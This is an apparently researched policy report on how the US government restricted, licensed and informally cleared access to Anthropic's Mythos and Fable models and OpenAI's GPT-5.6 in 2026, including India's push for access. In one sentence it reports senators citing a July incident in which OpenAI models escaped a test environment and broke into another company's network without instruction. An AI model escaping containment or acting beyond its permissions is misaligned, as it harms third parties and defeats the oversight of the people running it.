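Lutnick kept the power to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the license requirements for either model "should circumstances change." The remaining requirements would stay in effect "until further notice," according to the letter quoted in Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). A power company that built its security work around Mythos 5 could therefore have suddenly lost access to it.

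The letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. A reasonable explanation is that officials could limit the risk from Mythos 5 by choosing its users. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its safety depended on safeguards that Anthropic and the government were still discussing.

### Who was on the list

Annex A covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic described them as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers." The day after the letter, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that it was unclear which companies were on the list.

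About 200 firms had used Mythos through Project Glasswing earlier in June, Wingrove and Metz report, so roughly half as many regained access. All the approved organizations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If so, every foreign partner still had no access to Mythos 5.

The public knows little about how officials chose the approved organizations. Anthropic said these organizations "operate and defend critical infrastructure," but so do Swift and Euroclear, two Belgian companies that Anthropic had accepted as partners on June 2. Nationality must also have mattered, unless officials had not finished checking the foreign partners. Their suspicions about the South Korean telecom company would have given them a reason to start with Americans. It is unclear whether Anthropic proposed the names or Commerce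 picked them.

### The same four users

The four people who lost access to Fable on June 12 were still without it on June 26. Some of them could now use Mythos 5 without Anthropic needing a license, depending on where they worked:

| User | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian engineer in Bengaluru | No license needed if the employer is in Annex A | License needed |
| The same engineer, working in San Francisco on a visa | No license needed if the employer is in Annex A | License needed |
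| US citizen in Bengaluru | No license needed if the employer is in Annex A | License needed |
| Canadian on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco, on a visa | No license needed | License needed |

If the engineer in Bengaluru worked for Infosys, the letter did not change their access. If they worked at the Indian office of an American company listed in Annex A, they probably regained access. But American companies often run such offices through a separate Indian subsidiary, in which case access would depend on how Annex A named the employer. The same applied to the US citizen in Bengaluru.

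The Canadian could work with Mythos 5 but still could not work on the repair to Fable that officials were waiting for.

In practice, the list of exceptions to the export control also determined which US customers could use Mythos 5, including those the export rules had never covered. Anthropic did not need a license to serve an American hospital whose staff were all US citizens working in the United States. But it said it was restoring Mythos 5 to "the approved set of providers," so an unlisted hospital would still have had no access, along with the foreign partners.

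### OpenAI's 20 customers

OpenAI was in a similar position without any license requirement. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model on June 24 with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

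A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's tests partly support that description. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws. In tests on the Firefox and Chromium browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk, but acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way of using a model.

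OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and thought it might have to stagger the release. It did not expect the government to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 of them, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer," according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (2026), a CNN story published in Egypt Independent.

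OpenAI sent the government a list of names and got feedback on it. According to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, OpenAI executives said they could not share details of how the White House made its choices. A company that wanted GPT-5.6 therefore had no published standard to meet, and OpenAI might not have been able to explain a refusal.

It is unclear whether the first group included any foreign customers. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI had not named any of the roughly 20 customers. The executives told WIRED that OpenAI would add more customers the following week, including some international partners. That suggests the first group was mostly or entirely American.

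CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On July 7 OpenAI announced that it was "expanding preview access globally now," according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. The general release followed on July 9, 13 days after the limited one. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical abilities "impressive," according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

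In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a source described a green light from the administration, but a White House official responded that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official was right that no law required OpenAI to ask. But the White House made its request less than two weeks after Commerce had forced OpenAI's main rival to take two models offline, so OpenAI would have taken a serious risk by refusing.

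### What Anthropic promised on June 30

Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30, in another letter to Brown. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Only the commitment to cooperate had appeared in the June 26 letter, where it covered just Mythos and Fable.

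Anthropic published a longer version the same day, with four undertakings:

- **Early government testing.** Before broadly releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, Anthropic will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards. Its own technical staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- **Rapid reporting of jailbreaks.** When Anthropic learns of a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its reports on attackers before publishing them.
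- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's AI security priorities and provide computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common industry standard.** It will work with officials and competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for the security and evaluation of frontier models.

Early testing is probably the most important of these, because it lets officials object before the public has the model. In June they acted three days after Fable's release, when customers were already using it. Reporting jailbreaks quickly should also help, since the government learned of the June flaw through Amazon.

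But the undertakings are vague. Anthropic did not say how many days before release the government would get a model, how fast it would report a jailbreak, or how much computing power it would provide. It is also hard to tell how much the government gained by keeping the models offline, because Anthropic described the four undertakings as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had already been working with the government on testing before release for nearly two years.

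Anthropic invited outside researchers to submit any jailbreaks they found in Fable and began creating a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It was also developing its severity scale for jailbreaks with several other companies, including Amazon.

Lutnick again kept Commerce's power to bring back the license requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments," according to the letter as quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The law firm objects that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The provision for changed circumstances is more worrying for Anthropic, because the company could keep every promise and still receive another order.

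Fable became available again worldwide on July 1, so all four users could use it. Anthropic no longer needed a license to offer Mythos 5 to anyone, but it continued to coordinate with the government on restoring access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

### Flexible problem-solving or unpublished licensing

The administration presented the outcome as a success. On June 26, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said, "In just two weeks, we have worked diligently" to keep America ahead in AI while protecting its security.

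Officials restored access in stages, first to a group of network defenders and four days later to the public. The usual 90-day licensing process could easily have taken longer. Altman had hoped in his memo for a release a "couple of weeks later," and OpenAI's customers waited about that long.

In a post quoted by SmarterX, Altman wrote that a required preview period giving experts more time to look for a model's weaknesses "is not a bad idea," but he disliked "the government picking the customers."

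Testing a model and choosing its users are separate tasks. CAISI could have tested GPT-5.6 while OpenAI picked its own 20 customers, perhaps under security conditions that the government published. The need for speed doesn't explain the secrecy, because officials could have described in a page what kinds of organization qualified for Mythos 5 without revealing anything about the jailbreak. In Anthropic's case, the two weeks that Kass praised were spent resolving a shutdown that the government had caused.

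Critics said the arrangement amounted to licensing. In *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, described an "informal" licensing regime with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called it a "backdoor licensing regime" built from existing legal powers. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding who got access, with "No law. No process. No oversight."

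"Licensing" was literally correct for Anthropic until June 30, because the company needed a license to serve anyone covered by the order and not exempted from it. For OpenAI, the word describes the practical effect. The critics' main worry was favoritism, because officials who approve customers without published criteria can reward friends and punish opponents, and a company that loses out has no one to appeal to. This argument is about what such a system allows. It isn't evidence that officials kept out a customer for political reasons, though outsiders would struggle to find such evidence without the lists or the reasons for them.

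Some critics wanted the government to stay involved under clearer rules. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter of August 3, Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators accepted that officials might have had real security concerns in June. They also pointed to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so. Yet they called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked it to explain, within 30 days:

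- how it distinguishes an isolated jailbreak or a fixable flaw from a capability that creates unacceptable risk
- what notice a company gets, and how it can submit technical evidence or appeal
- what law allows officials to request changes to a model informally while an export control remains a possible penalty
- how it will avoid cutting off American customers, allied users and foreign employees who pose no security risk

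The third question applies to the "many changes" that OpenAI made to GPT-5.6. If officials had ordered those changes in a published rule, other developers could have read it and prepared their own models. Anthropic, which had just promised the government closer cooperation, also called for formal rules on June 30, arguing that they should be "codified in strong regulation" and apply equally to every frontier developer.

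## Review before release and clearance for more countries, July to December 2026

Officials were already writing formal rules when Anthropic called for them. On June 2, ten days before the order against the company, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a process for testing frontier models before release. The White House says the agencies finished on time, but it has not published the process.

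### Executive Order 14409

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) concerns models with advanced hacking abilities, which it calls "covered frontier models." Officials identify them with classified tests. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director and several other officials.

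The Treasury, Defense and Homeland Security departments lead the work. Commerce has only a consulting role, through its standards institute, and the order doesn't mention BIS, the office that licenses exports.

A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask whether its model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it before everyone else. So the White House's written policy let officials help choose customers, if the developer agreed, before Commerce sent its first letter to Anthropic.

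The government can have early access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to "other trusted partners." The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this correctly, but news reports usually describe the period as 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to 50 security companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1, officials could have it from September 1, two months before the public. A developer that gave officials only two days would also comply with the order.

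The order says that its section on frontier models does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." This limits only what that section authorizes. Another section preserves departments' existing legal powers, including Commerce's power over exports, so Lutnick could impose a license requirement ten days later without contradicting the order. Anthropic could not have sued to enforce the provision, because the order creates no rights enforceable against the government.

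Much of the order is about helping American cyber defenders. It directs CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order never mentions allies. It doesn't define "trusted partners," so the term could include a foreign bank or government, though the order doesn't explicitly include either.

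### The unpublished framework

On July 1, Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that the government and AI companies were close to agreeing on voluntary standards. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who could use advanced models in the United States and abroad. Foreign partners waiting for Mythos 5 had reason to hope for an answer within weeks.

On August 3, an official said the White House's AI framework had been "complete by the deadline," but the White House would not say what it contained, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with selected companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that they did not plan to publish it and that it was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union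 declined to comment, and Britain did not respond.

The public knows the framework's contents only from what people briefed on those meetings told Axios. The framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either of those terms. During the government's review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Several officials take part, and no single office runs the review.

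Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. This timing makes sense if officials want to test the safeguards as well as the model, since a developer may finish the safeguards last. But it leaves less time to fix a serious flaw before the planned release date.

The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. Chinese companies make many of the best ones. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). A foreign company waiting for clearance to use a restricted American model could download an open one.

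The order and the framework leave three separate decisions with different people:

| Decision | Who makes it | Can the government enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model is covered | NSA director | The label alone does not oblige a developer to do anything |
| Which partners get a covered model early | The developer, together with officials | Not under the executive order |
| Whether foreign access needs an export license | Commerce, usually through BIS | Yes, with criminal and civil penalties |

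Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime." Semafor also reported industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a process they knew so little about. Another Fortune article (2026) reported that smaller and open-source developers feared a few dominant firms were shaping the rules in their own favor.

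There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests classified, since publishing them could show attackers which abilities the government fears most. That case doesn't apply to the rules for choosing partners, because officials could say whether a Japanese bank is eligible without revealing how they measure a model's hacking skills.

The framework is voluntary, but that word is a little misleading because every developer at the August meeting had seen what happened to Anthropic in June. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces."

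### What clearance for foreign partners rests on

Lutnick withdrew the license requirement on June 30, so Anthropic no longer needed permission to share Mythos 5. But the company wrote the same day that it was still coordinating with the government to give the model to the "broader set of domestic and international partners" in Project Glasswing.

The delay is unlikely to be due to a remaining license requirement, because Anthropic said the controls on both models had been lifted. The ordinary export rules still applied, including the restrictions on embargoed countries, but they would not explain a delay for a bank in Amsterdam.

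The June order had never required a license to serve US citizens in the United States, yet after June 30 Anthropic was still consulting the government about domestic partners as well as foreign ones. Export law can't explain the domestic consultations, so officials' influence over both groups probably came from somewhere else.

An agreement fits the evidence better. Officials and Anthropic had been discussing Mythos partners since the spring, and the company had promised on June 9 to consult the government about new users. The executive order describes the same kind of cooperation in choosing partners. Anthropic says it worked closely with several agencies while the government developed that approach.

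But the terms of any such agreement are not public. None of the four commitments Anthropic made on June 30 gives the government a say over individual customers. If Anthropic did agree to that, the agreement may be in the unpublished framework or in private correspondence, or it may only be an unwritten practice.

The threat of another letter makes any agreement hard to abandon. Lutnick kept the power to restore the license requirement, which he had imposed in a single afternoon in June. If officials objected to a foreign partner now, Anthropic could legally ignore them, but it would risk losing its foreign customers for that model, and perhaps all of them, as it did in June.

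So the clearance most likely rests on cooperation, with export controls in reserve. This would also explain why it outlasted the June dispute. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 21, 2026) describes the company as still expanding Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government," with a focus on critical infrastructure.

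It is unclear when each foreign partner regained access to Mythos 5. Anthropic added a note on July 1 that access to both models "is now restored," without saying for whom. Chatham House said international partners were still waiting that month. By October, Anthropic had told Glasswing members that their existing access would continue, so at least some foreign members had probably regained access by then.

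### From application to access

Until October, organizations became Glasswing partners mainly when Anthropic selected them in consultation with officials. On October 6 the company opened a more ordinary route to access by adding Mythos 5.1 to its Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some safeguards for security professionals. The program had previously covered only the less restricted Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic also moved existing Glasswing members into the program's highest tier.

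Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, describes three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Approved users | Target for a decision | US government review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | No default limit | Two days | None mentioned |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Two weeks, though reviews were taking longer | None mentioned |
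| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids or interbank networks | Up to 25 | None | Every application |

All three tiers include Mythos, a large change from June, when officials were approving Mythos 5 organization by organization. Going by the published rules, a Canadian hospital's security team could now get a version of Mythos through Defense Access without a US official reviewing its application. Officials might have agreed to this in advance or might still see some applications, but Anthropic mentions government review only for the highest tier.

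Suppose the company that runs the Dutch power grid wants Mythos for its own security team. Its application would go roughly like this:

1. An administrator applies through Anthropic's online portal, giving the company's legal name, address and registration number. The administrator also has to be ready to verify their own identity.
2. The company describes its security work and confirms that it has certain protections in place, such as login methods that resist phishing.
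3. Anthropic decides whether the company qualifies for Defense Access, which it says suits most operators of critical infrastructure.
4. If the company also wants to stage attacks on the systems that control the grid, it applies for Specialized Access. It has to show that it is authorized to test them and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access.
5. Anthropic reviews that request "in depth in collaboration with the US government." The company can use a lower tier in the meantime if it qualifies for one.
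6. If Anthropic approves, the company's administrator gives access to particular employees. A company that reaches Mythos through a cloud provider waits about five more business days.

The guide does not restrict the program to Americans or require proof of citizenship. Individual researchers can identify themselves with a driver's license, which usually does not show nationality. Government testing teams can apply for Red Team Access, and the guide does not say that the government has to be American.

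Nationality can still matter indirectly. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic might reject an organization, including its legal and regulatory environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities or compel the organization to give up its access. Anthropic gave similar reasons in 2025 for banning Chinese-owned companies. It is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, which could count against some contractors in allied countries.

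The fifth step is the least documented. Anthropic and the government have not explained:

- which agency reviews the application, and whether one agency's objection is enough to stop it
- what would make a foreign organization acceptable
- whether Anthropic can approve an organization that officials oppose
- how long officials have to respond
- whether a rejected applicant learns that the objection came from the government

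An export license would offer more protection on several of these points. BIS must meet deadlines and give legal grounds for a refusal. In an informal review, Anthropic can tell the Dutch company to reapply after seven days, but the company may not know what to change.

Anthropic said existing Glasswing members did not need "reapproval for current models," which suggests they might need it for future ones. Anthropic also said it was working with the government to make more organizations eligible, "both in the US and internationally," so officials seem to have some influence over the general rules as well as individual cases.

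### Who abroad could use the later models

Getting access was much simpler for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 and that Fable 5.1 became generally available at the start of September. The technology site tbreak noted that Anthropic listed the United Arab Emirates as a supported country for both its app and its programming interface. The Emirates had not been among the 18 partner countries in the 2025 rule on model weights, but its residents did not need that status to use Fable.

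Mythos 5.1, released alongside it, was again available only to vetted partners, in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. On September 9 Teresa Carlson, Anthropic's head of public-sector business, announced that Fable 5.1 was available on the company's platform for the US government. Speaking alongside the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, she said the company wanted both the government and "our five eye community" to be able to use all of its tools, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing group made up of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

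This is the clearest public sign that Anthropic gives one group of countries priority for government use. But Carlson described an aim, and she did not give a date for the other four governments or say that Washington had cleared them. She also said Anthropic planned to offer Mythos "on the high side," meaning on classified systems, and that some organizations were not ready for its full capabilities. An allied intelligence agency might get the model on classified systems long before or long after a private company in the same country gets access.

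Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Fable 5.2 is the version for general use. Its safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to weaker models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams abroad can apply for Mythos 5.2 through the same three tiers. Biologists apply through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

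The same page shows why controlling foreign access through the Mythos name alone would be hard. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, while Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7% and Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. The three models ranked in the same order on a second test, rediscovering known software flaws. By the time Anthropic opened its new tiers in October, an Opus model without safeguards was already better at these tasks than the newest Mythos at the time, and a rule that named only Mythos would not have covered it. Anthropic's tiers avoid this problem because access depends on the work an organization does, and the same conditions apply to every model in the program.

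Foreign customers could also benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since August 21, companies with an Enterprise plan have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. The customer chooses a set of files and gets back a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested fix, but can't ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic has also been working with security companies to build Mythos into their products in a similar way. Its announcement mentions the government's role in adding Glasswing partners, but not in deciding which companies can run a scan.

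For a foreign bank that only wants to repair its own software, this may be nearly as useful as full access. It also avoids most of the legal argument about exports, since a patch for the bank's own code is unlikely to count as controlled technology. The main weakness is that an attacker could load someone else's open-source program and receive a list of its flaws. Anthropic intends the scans for code that customers own, so it still has to know who its customers are and watch for misuse.

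Much less is known about OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which came out in the second half of the year. Anthropic's comparison table for Mythos 5.2 includes GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, so OpenAI seems to have kept offering a separate version for security work, as it did with GPT-5.5. It is unclear who outside the United States could use GPT-6 Cyber, or whether officials approved its customers as they had for the GPT-5.6 preview.

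| Model | General public abroad | Vetted organizations abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes, from July 1 | Yes |
| Mythos 5 | No direct access; Enterprise customers could run scans from August 21 | Through Glasswing; dates of restored access unpublished |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes, from the start of September, in supported countries | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | Limited at first; open to applications from October 6 |
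| Fable 5.2 | Yes, from November 9, in supported countries | Yes |
| Mythos 5.2 | No | Open to applications |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Unclear | Unclear |

### Countries, alliances and Pax Silica

The government has not published a list of countries whose organizations can use restricted models. The closest was the 2025 rule's list of 18 partners, but that rule covered copies of a model's weights and never took effect. Anthropic's list of supported countries is a company policy. The unpublished framework could contain a list, but Fortune reported in August that the public and much of the industry did not even know who the "trusted partners" were.

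Some countries have hoped that diplomatic agreements on AI would bring better access. The most prominent agreement is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration at the start. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026, and India joined in February.

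Pax Silica's members differ from the countries on the 2025 list. Israel, Singapore, India and the two Gulf states were not on that list, and France and Germany were on it but were not among Pax Silica's first signatories. The declaration is a political statement about cooperation, not a treaty, and does not promise members access to any particular model.

Membership seems to have offered little protection in June. Japanese and British users lost Fable and Mythos 5 at the same time as everyone else, and the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were reportedly all American. South Korea had been a member from the beginning, but SK Telecom still came under suspicion.

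Membership in Pax Silica could still help informally, for example if reviewers are more willing to trust a company from a country that cooperates on export controls. But in its instructions for applicants, Anthropic doesn't ask whether their country belongs to Pax Silica or has joined the San Francisco Declaration, another international statement, from November 2026. Applicants from member countries have to provide the same evidence as others.

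### What Congress could change

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, would affect foreign access most directly because it would give BIS explicit power over remote use. BIS would no longer have to argue that using a model is the same as exporting it.

This could make the rules clearer for the Dutch grid company. The regulations that BIS would have to write could amount to the first official country list for using models. If Anthropic needed a license to serve the company, it would apply to a known office with deadlines, and BIS would have to explain a refusal.

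The bill would not replace the informal system, however. It covers only foreign persons, so officials' influence over American customers would still depend on the developers' cooperation. It also would not require the White House to publish its framework or explain how it chooses trusted partners.

The bill might even make informal clearance harder to refuse. A developer that receives an export-control letter today can argue that Congress never gave Commerce power over remote access. If the bill became law and BIS wrote rules covering the model, that argument would mostly disappear. Developers would have more reason to drop a foreign customer when an official asked, without waiting for a formal order.

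## India's access, from 2025 to December 2026

Indian companies could not use the partner-country exception in the 2025 rule on model weights. Seventeen months later, Anthropic admitted organizations from India and other countries to Project Glasswing. By then, US officials had begun to call India a "trusted partner," though neither they nor Anthropic had said publicly how a country could become one.

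### Why India wanted Mythos

A flaw in Indian software can cause damage far from India, because Indian companies write and maintain systems for banks and technology firms around the world. Infosys, for example, makes Finacle, which financial firms use in many countries. The same companies also run government systems in India. Infosys runs the service-tax system and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) runs the passport system, according to ThePrint's *Mythos risk prompts India to test for financial software flaws* (2026), a Bloomberg story.

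The government has also moved basic services onto shared digital systems. It is working to enroll all 1.4 billion residents in Aadhaar, the national ID program. A public payment network called UPI lets customers of different banks pay each other by phone. A serious flaw in either system could affect hundreds of millions of people, so officials wanted to find flaws before attackers did.

Indians are heavy users of American models too. Anthropic (2026) reported in February that India was the second-largest market for Claude.ai, and that nearly half of Claude use there was for computer and mathematical tasks. Anthropic's annualized revenue in India had doubled since October 2025. One customer, Emergent, had built a platform entirely with Claude that had two million users. The June order left older Claude models running, so a company like Emergent could keep operating, but a broader order could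 have forced it to close.

### Two months of requests

Anthropic's first Glasswing partners, in April, included no Indian organizations. Within ten days, Razorpay, Pine Labs and the parent company of the payment app Paytm had asked to test Anthropic's Mythos model on their own systems, according to Bloomberg's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). Later that month, Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman said the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) was talking to the US administration, Anthropic and organizations already testing the model, according to cioNetworks' *India Engages US and Anthropic Over Mythos AI Access* (2026). Officials said they would not represent private companies in these talks, so the payment firms had to seek access themselves.

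In early May, Free Press Journal relayed a report that India was pressing for Anthropic's models to be hosted inside the country because officials worried about sensitive data on foreign servers. By late May, the Ministry of External Affairs was leading talks with Washington, and the government had picked a facility for testing Mythos with sensitive data.

It is unclear whether India was asking for its own copy of the model or only for a secure site from which to use it. The United States would find it much harder to cut India off from a copy on an Indian server, but it would first have to let the weights leave the United States. A secure site in India connected to an American server would be easier for the United States to allow, but Indian data would still leave India and access could still end suddenly.

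Anthropic told Indian authorities that the US government would decide whether and when any country or company got Mythos, according to Indian officials cited by ThePrint. This is some of the best evidence that foreign access depended on informal clearance before the June order, when no license was required. But the account is secondhand, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to blame Washington when it was turning down one of its largest markets. The US ambassador, Sergio Gor, gave a compatible account in May, saying that Washington was "definitely looking at" some of India's requests.

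Chaudhuri (2026), in *Securing Access to Frontier AI*, argued that India was at a disadvantage because it is not a treaty ally. Many US allies already had procedures for handling controlled technology that they could adapt for AI models. India had no such procedures to adapt, and getting export waivers for jet engines and drones had taken enormous effort and a push from the White House. Chaudhuri expected Japan, South Korea, Britain and several others to be among the first to get access. He proposed a "Trusted AI Corridor," in which the two governments would agree on the assurances India had to give and the access it would get in return.

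Two weeks later, Anthropic admitted Indian organizations at the same time as Japanese and South Korean ones. Chaudhuri seems to have overestimated how long India would wait for its first few places, but he was right that India had no agreed terms to rely on after getting them.

### The first Indian partners

Indian officials confirmed on June 3 that fewer than ten Indian organizations had received early access. They came from cybersecurity, telecommunications, banking and finance, according to MyInd's *India secures early access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI for critical sectors* (2026), which summarizes an Economic Times report. One official said Anthropic had asked the new partners not to discuss the details for a couple of days.

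The same officials said the major Indian IT services companies were not on the list. But Business Today, citing Bloomberg, named Infosys and TCS, two of the largest, as new partners. Anthropic never published the names, so the public can't tell which account is right.

Reports about government bodies also conflict. MyInd reported that the government would get access later, through selected public organizations that could include CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. Business Today listed CERT-In as already a partner. On June 6, Rediff's *Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI For Cybersecurity* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said both government agencies and private firms had access. Yet MeitY was still asking for access in July, and in November its officials described CERT-In's access as new.

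The most likely explanation is that Anthropic accepted CERT-In in June but the agency never started using the model. New partners first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and they had only ten days to do so before the order. Some of the private firms may also have been accepted without ever using the model.

### The cutoff in India

On June 12, Indian users lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 along with everyone else. In the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked*, Chowdhury (2026) described India as suddenly cut off from a model it had only just gained. But the order named Mythos 5, and Anthropic had approved the Indian partners for the earlier Mythos Preview. No report establishes whether any Indian organization was using Mythos Preview by then or could continue to use it.

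The order came shortly after Anthropic announced a partnership with TCS to bring its models to more Indian businesses. Singh (2026) interviewed founders the next day for *As Anthropic suspends access to new models, India debates its AI future*. One was Vijay Rayapati of Atomicwork, a software company with about 25 employees in the United States and most of its product engineers in Bengaluru. He argued that any company whose AI team included anyone who was not a US citizen was now at a competitive disadvantage.

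That wasn't quite true in June, because Anthropic had cut off Americans as well. It would be true if Anthropic could apply an order to foreigners alone. In that case, Atomicwork's American staff would have the newest model, but not their colleagues in Bengaluru. Anthropic's updated privacy policy lets it collect citizenship data, which would make such an order easier to carry out.

### Krishnan's talks in Washington

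S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, raised the matter in Washington on June 25, at a summit of the US-led supply-chain group Pax Silica. He said India needed to understand how the United States saw the issue and whether it could be a reliable supplier, because "we can't have abrupt cutoffs." *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that, according to Krishnan, US officials had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue."

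Krishnan went further in an interview with the South China Morning Post, saying US officials had mentioned that access to technology "once it is provided, will not be cut off." He added, "I think that was an assurance." *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the Americans were considering an internal review of models before their release.

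Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, was more guarded. Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026) quotes him describing "very sensitive national security discussions." In a longer quotation in *US-India AI Talks* (2026), he said the United States intended to continue "a gradual measured approach to how we release Anthropic's models" that would be safe for both countries and other trusted partners. He gave no dates and did not repeat the promise Krishnan had described.

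Neither government has published a text of the assurance. Krishnan called it an "understanding," and his "I think" suggests that he was interpreting what he had heard. As far as is publicly known, it was a spoken diplomatic statement that India could not enforce. It protected only existing access, so it did not cover CERT-In, which was still waiting for Mythos.

Commerce's letters quickly weakened the assurance. The organizations that got Mythos 5 back the day after the talks were reportedly all American. When Lutnick withdrew the order on June 30, he kept the power to reimpose it, and the passages made public contain no exception for trusted partners. Helberg works for the State Department, so even a firm promise from him might not have stopped Commerce from sending another letter.

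On June 30, before news of the withdrawal, unnamed Indian government sources said that the United States was going through an approval process and wanted some restrictions on AI before it spread widely. Their account matches Krishnan's description of a review before release and President Trump's executive order of June 2. Indian officials seem to have understood that they might get future models later than Americans, whatever happened to the ban.

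### Still asking in July

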